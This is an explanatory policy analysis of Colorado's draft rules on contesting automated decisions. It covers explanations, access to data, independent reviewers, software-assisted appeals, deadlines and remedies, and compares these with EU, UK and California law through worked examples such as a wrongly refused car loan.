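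The US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, objected to the presumption in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), arguing that it catches a trained reviewer who reaches the same conclusion as the software on independent grounds. That is true, but a reviewer who rubber-stamps recommendations also agrees with the software, and only the company has the records needed to tell the two apart. The rebuttal causes a different problem, because a bank might use it to deny an appeal to an applicant whose officer read the whole file but misunderstood it. That applicant needs a second look too.

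### What the applicant needs to know

People can contest a decision only if they can identify its grounds and investigate what may be wrong with those grounds. Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment that a graduate student filed on the Colorado rules, makes this point.

The August draft gave companies 30 days to send a notice describing the decision, the software's role and the role of any human reviewer. Companies also had to state the principal reasons in specific terms, such as "credit score and length of employment" rather than "internal standards". If a score was one of the reasons, the company had to disclose it and the data behind it. In one of the department's examples, a tenant who has to pay a larger deposit learns that she scored 82 out of 100 for the risk of damaging property, based on her rental history and credit score.

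Even a reason that meets this standard may not help much. If the bank's letter gives "insufficient income" as the reason, the woman may conclude that her salary of €2,400 is too low. If the letter instead gives "average income of €1,650 over the last six months", she can see that the bank has included her leave. Neither can spot the mistake until she tells the bank about the leave or the bank tells her the average.

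The October draft dropped the separate duty to state the principal reasons, according to Mondaq. This matters more to rejected job applicants, who have no general federal right to reasons, than to refused borrowers, who are usually entitled to specific reasons under federal credit law.

Both drafts let people request the personal data used in the decision, including their score or rank. Crenshaw wants companies to disclose only the categories of data behind a score, because competitors or fraudsters could use the scores to work out how a model operates. Someone who submits hundreds of invented applications might manage that, but one applicant would learn very little about the formula from one score. Disclosing only the category "income" would not have shown the woman the €1,650 figure. If a company needs to keep its formula secret, it could still disclose the figures that went into it.

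Access also lets people correct false data. Under the August draft, if the company got the data from somebody else and had no documents supporting it, the person's word was enough to show it was wrong. The company then had to repeat the decision with the corrected data and send the person the result. This would help the man whose credit file included a stranger's debts, but it might not help the woman, whose average income really was €1,650. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) notes in *A view from DC* that opinions, predictions and scores are not correctable in Colorado. The woman's complaint is that the average is a poor guide to what she earns now, so she needs a person to reconsider the decision.

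### What the EU Court of Justice requires of an explanation

The EU Court of Justice set out a similar rule about explanations in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The customer wanted to know how the check worked.

The court held that people in this position are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their data. A complex formula is not enough, because most people could not understand it. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. For the car loan, the bank could write: "With a monthly income of €2,400 instead of €1,650, your estimated risk of default would have been 8% instead of 12%." The woman could then see which document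 to send without knowing any statistics.

The court linked this right to the appeal because people need to understand a decision to contest it. If a company considers the information a trade secret, it must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides the matter by weighing the company's interests against the applicant's.

It is still uncertain how much detail will satisfy this test. The Dutch data protection authority's 2026 draft guidance on explaining automated decisions may clarify this.

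### A fresh reviewer

Colorado's August draft required that, "whenever feasible", the person who reconsidered a decision be neither the person who made it nor that person's subordinate. A junior loan officer may find it hard to tell the head of lending that he misread a payslip. The draft also required companies to keep senior managers from steering the reviewer and to protect the reviewer from retaliation. "Whenever feasible" presumably allows for a small lender with only one loan officer.

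The October version would let companies use outside reviewers. According to Mondaq, the contract would have to keep the company from influencing individual reviews, and the company could supervise the reviewers' general performance but not particular outcomes. Allowing outside reviewers would help the small lender, but a firm that wants its contract renewed may still hesitate to reverse many of its client's decisions.

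Under the August draft, the reviewer would then work out what kind of review could change the outcome. If the software had malfunctioned, the company might fix it and run the case again. If the software had lacked important information, the reviewer would probably have to consider evidence from the applicant. In the department's example, a landlord refuses to renew a tenant's lease because software predicts that the tenant will not pay. The data includes breaches of the rental agreement that an investigation had cleared him of. Running the software again would not help because the data would still leave out the investigation, so a person has to read the tenant's documents.

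Another of the department's examples is less convincing. A shopper applies for a store credit card at the checkout and is refused. The reviewer finds that the software worked properly and that the shopper's credit score was below the threshold, so the reviewer confirms the refusal without examining the underlying evidence. But the act defines meaningful review as including relevant, available primary evidence. Software can also work as designed and still refuse the wrong person, as it did when it averaged in three months of parental leave.

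An appeal's outcome could therefore depend on how the applicant words it. If the woman writes "I was on parental leave until May, and my latest payslip is attached", her case resembles the tenant's. If she writes "I can afford this loan", the reviewer may treat her like the shopper. The draft required companies to let people explain their objection and attach evidence, but applicants cannot tell from a blank box what would help. A bank could ask directly whether the applicant's income has changed in the last six months.

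After the review, the company had to tell the person what kind of review it had done and give reasons based on the evidence in that case. It also had to keep a record of the reviewer's identity and training, the times, the decision and a written justification. The record had to list the primary evidence available to the reviewer, rather than the evidence the reviewer opened, so it could include a payslip that nobody had read.

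The draft also treated a full reversal as a sign that a review had been meaningful, but a reviewer could reverse every refusal without opening a file.

### Should software help with an appeal?

The August draft banned any use of automated decision-making technology to assist the review. The Colorado Department of Law did not give its reasons in the rule, but an obvious one is that if the software used to refuse the woman is also used to assess her appeal, it may repeat the original mistake. A different tool might make a different mistake, but the reviewer could still accept its assessment without reading the payslip.

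But good software can help people find mistakes, as the AI assistant did for law students in the Los Angeles court experiment. The August draft would probably have prohibited using that assistant in a Colorado appeal, because the assistant suggested whether each legal requirement was met.

The officer time added by a ban on software in appeals depends on how many people appeal. Suppose 250 refused applicants do so, and each appeal takes 40 minutes without software. If software saved a quarter of that time, the ban would add about 42 hours of work, or six working days for one officer. That is a modest amount of time if the ban leads the bank to overturn many more wrongful refusals, though no experiment has tested whether it would. With 25,000 appeals, the ban would add about 4,200 hours, and the bank might respond by spending less time on each appeal.

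Under the October draft, software still may not perform the review, but Mondaq reports that tools outside the act's definition may summarise, organise, translate or present information. Software could therefore find the three payslips and put them in order, but could not assess for the reviewer whether the applicant's income is sufficient. This keeps much of the time saving while leaving the judgement to a person. Summaries are the riskiest of the permitted uses. A summary that reads "income fell to €900 for three months" but omits the words "parental leave" repeats the original mistake, so the summary should link to the payslips and the reviewer should open them.

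The August ban was also hard to reconcile with the rest of the draft, which allowed a company to correct faulty software and run the case again as part of a review. The draft is best read as allowing software to recalculate a result after a person has established the facts, as the loan officer did when he entered the woman's current income.

### Deadlines and suspension

An appeal that succeeds too late may be worthless. Under both Colorado drafts, a company had 10 days to acknowledge a request for review and 45 days to complete it. If the notice arrives 30 days after the refusal and the woman asks for a review the next day, she may wait until day 76 for the result. If she asks for her data before requesting a review, which can take another 45 days, she may wait about four months. The GDPR generally gives companies one month to respond to a request, and they can take two more months if the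 request is complex.

To limit the harm from such delays, the August draft suspended the adverse outcome "where possible" until the company had corrected the data or finished the review. Suspension works well when a company is taking away something the person already has. The tenant can stay in the flat, and a bank can wait before sending a customer's card debt to a collection agency, another decision in the department's examples.

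Suspension does much less for someone who has been refused something new. If a bank suspends its refusal of a car loan, the applicant still has no loan. An employer could suspend a rejection by keeping the vacancy open, but that would delay the decision for every other candidate. Suspension is also too late once a shift has ended. For these decisions, a fast review matters more. A bank could answer simple appeals within a week and keep the 45 days for cases where it must wait for documents.

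### When a company may refuse to review

The August draft listed seven factors for deciding when a review is "commercially reasonable" and therefore required, including the harm to the person, whether the company could reverse it, the likely value of the evidence, the company's size and the cost of the review. No single factor was decisive. The draft presumed that a review was reasonable when someone faced a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need, unless the company could show that a review was impossible or could not change the outcome. The October version gave food, shelter and required medical care as examples of such needs, so applicants for a car loan or a job probably could not rely on the presumption.

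According to the National Law Review, the adopted rules still list factors such as harm, cost and the availability of qualified staff, and a company that declines a review must justify the refusal with specific evidence. This should make it harder for companies to refuse every request with the same standard sentence about resources.

Companies will often receive so few appeals that refusing to answer them is hard to defend. If an employer rejects 380 people and 5% of them appeal, it has 19 cases. At 14 minutes each, the time the recruiter spent on the payroll applicant, they take less than four and a half hours. Making it easier to appeal adds to this work, which strengthens a company's argument that it doesn't have time to answer. If the employer adds a one-click appeal button to its rejection email and 60% of the rejected candidates use it, it has 228 cases and 53 hours of work.

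Crenshaw complains that the department published no quantitative analysis of what the rules would cost. This is fair, since nobody can judge what is commercially reasonable without some idea of the cost. Crenshaw's claim that the act requires only a trained reviewer with authority to override the decision is less fair, because the act also requires the reviewer to consider primary evidence and not default to the software's output. EPIC, a privacy group, and two consumer and children's organisations asked for stronger rules.

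### Rights of appeal compared

Under the GDPR, a careful but mistaken human review can leave an applicant worse off than no review at all, because the right to contest a decision in Article 22(3) applies only to decisions that are solely automated. Article 22C of the UK GDPR has the same limit.

For credit, the EU has largely closed this gap. From November 20, 2026, its new Consumer Credit Directive will cover most consumer loans of up to €100,000. It gives people a right to human intervention whenever their creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, even if an officer made the final decision. They can ask for a clear explanation, give their side and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. If the lender refuses the loan, it must tell them about the automated processing and how to contest the result. The directive does not expressly require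 a different officer to carry out the review, so Colorado's August draft was stricter on this point.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions that a person has confirmed, including those in hiring. It gives people a right to an explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision, but no right to have anyone reconsider the decision. The article is tied to the Act's high-risk category, whose main rules do not apply until December 2027, so it may be of little use to applicants before then.

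| Law | Decisions covered | Explanation | Reconsideration by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22(3) | Solely automated, with significant effects | The procedure and principles actually applied | Yes |
| UK GDPR, Article 22C | Solely automated, with significant effects | Information about the decision | Yes |
| EU Consumer Credit Directive | Credit assessments that involve automated processing | The assessment, including its logic and risks | Yes |
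| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Decisions based on most high-risk systems, with significant adverse effects | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | No |
| California privacy rules | Significant decisions without human involvement | How the software reached its output and how the business used it | Yes, unless the business offers an opt-out instead |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Decisions that software materially influences | The decision and the software's role | If commercially reasonable |

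In California, a business can either let people opt out of an automated decision beforehand or let them appeal it to a person who can overturn it. An opt-out does not require anyone to prove a mistake, but people have to decide before they know whether the software will treat them badly. Zweifel-Keegan also describes an exception for hiring. An employer need not offer an opt-out or an appeal if it uses the tool only to assess how well candidates can do the job, and the tool does this without unlawful discrimination. A rejected candidate would have trouble showing that the exception does not apply, since the employer holds the evidence.

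### A loan, a job and a shift

Once a reviewer agrees that a decision was wrong, the company still has to decide what to do about it.

A wrongly refused loan is the easiest mistake to put right, because the bank can still lend the money. It should use the correct data and offer the terms it would have offered originally, even if its interest rates have since risen. But the applicant may already have borrowed elsewhere. If the woman could not wait and took a loan at 15% interest instead of 7%, she pays €278 a month instead of €239. Over four years, that will cost her almost €1,900 extra unless she can refinance cheaply. The bank could offer her a new loan to repay the old one and cover any early repayment fee.

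In hiring, the employer may have filled the job by the time an appeal succeeds, and dismissing the new employee would wrong somebody else. If the job is still open, the employer can invite the applicant to an interview, which restores the chance she lost. Otherwise, it can guarantee her an interview for the next similar vacancy and make sure the false score isn't used again. A quick appeal is better than either remedy. An employer that sends rejections on Monday could accept appeals until Friday and hold interviews the following week, which would delay hiring by a few days.

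Once a shift has passed, the only remedies are money or different shifts in future. The shop assistant who wanted at least 20 hours and got 12 in one week lost €104 at her wage of €13 an hour. The shop can pay her the difference or give her eight extra hours later. Extra hours may come from a colleague who did nothing wrong, and they will not help if she has already missed a rent payment. Objections before the rota is published are therefore much more useful than appeals afterwards.

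A successful appeal can also help people who never appealed. Suppose the 30 refusals the bank corrected came from three software faults, one of which was ignoring parental leave, and the same faults caused 400 of the 1,000 wrongful refusals. If the bank uses its records to find and reopen all 400 cases, it corrects 400 mistakes instead of 30. Colorado's August draft described how companies should reconsider the case of a person who asked, but did not require them to look for other people affected by the same faults.
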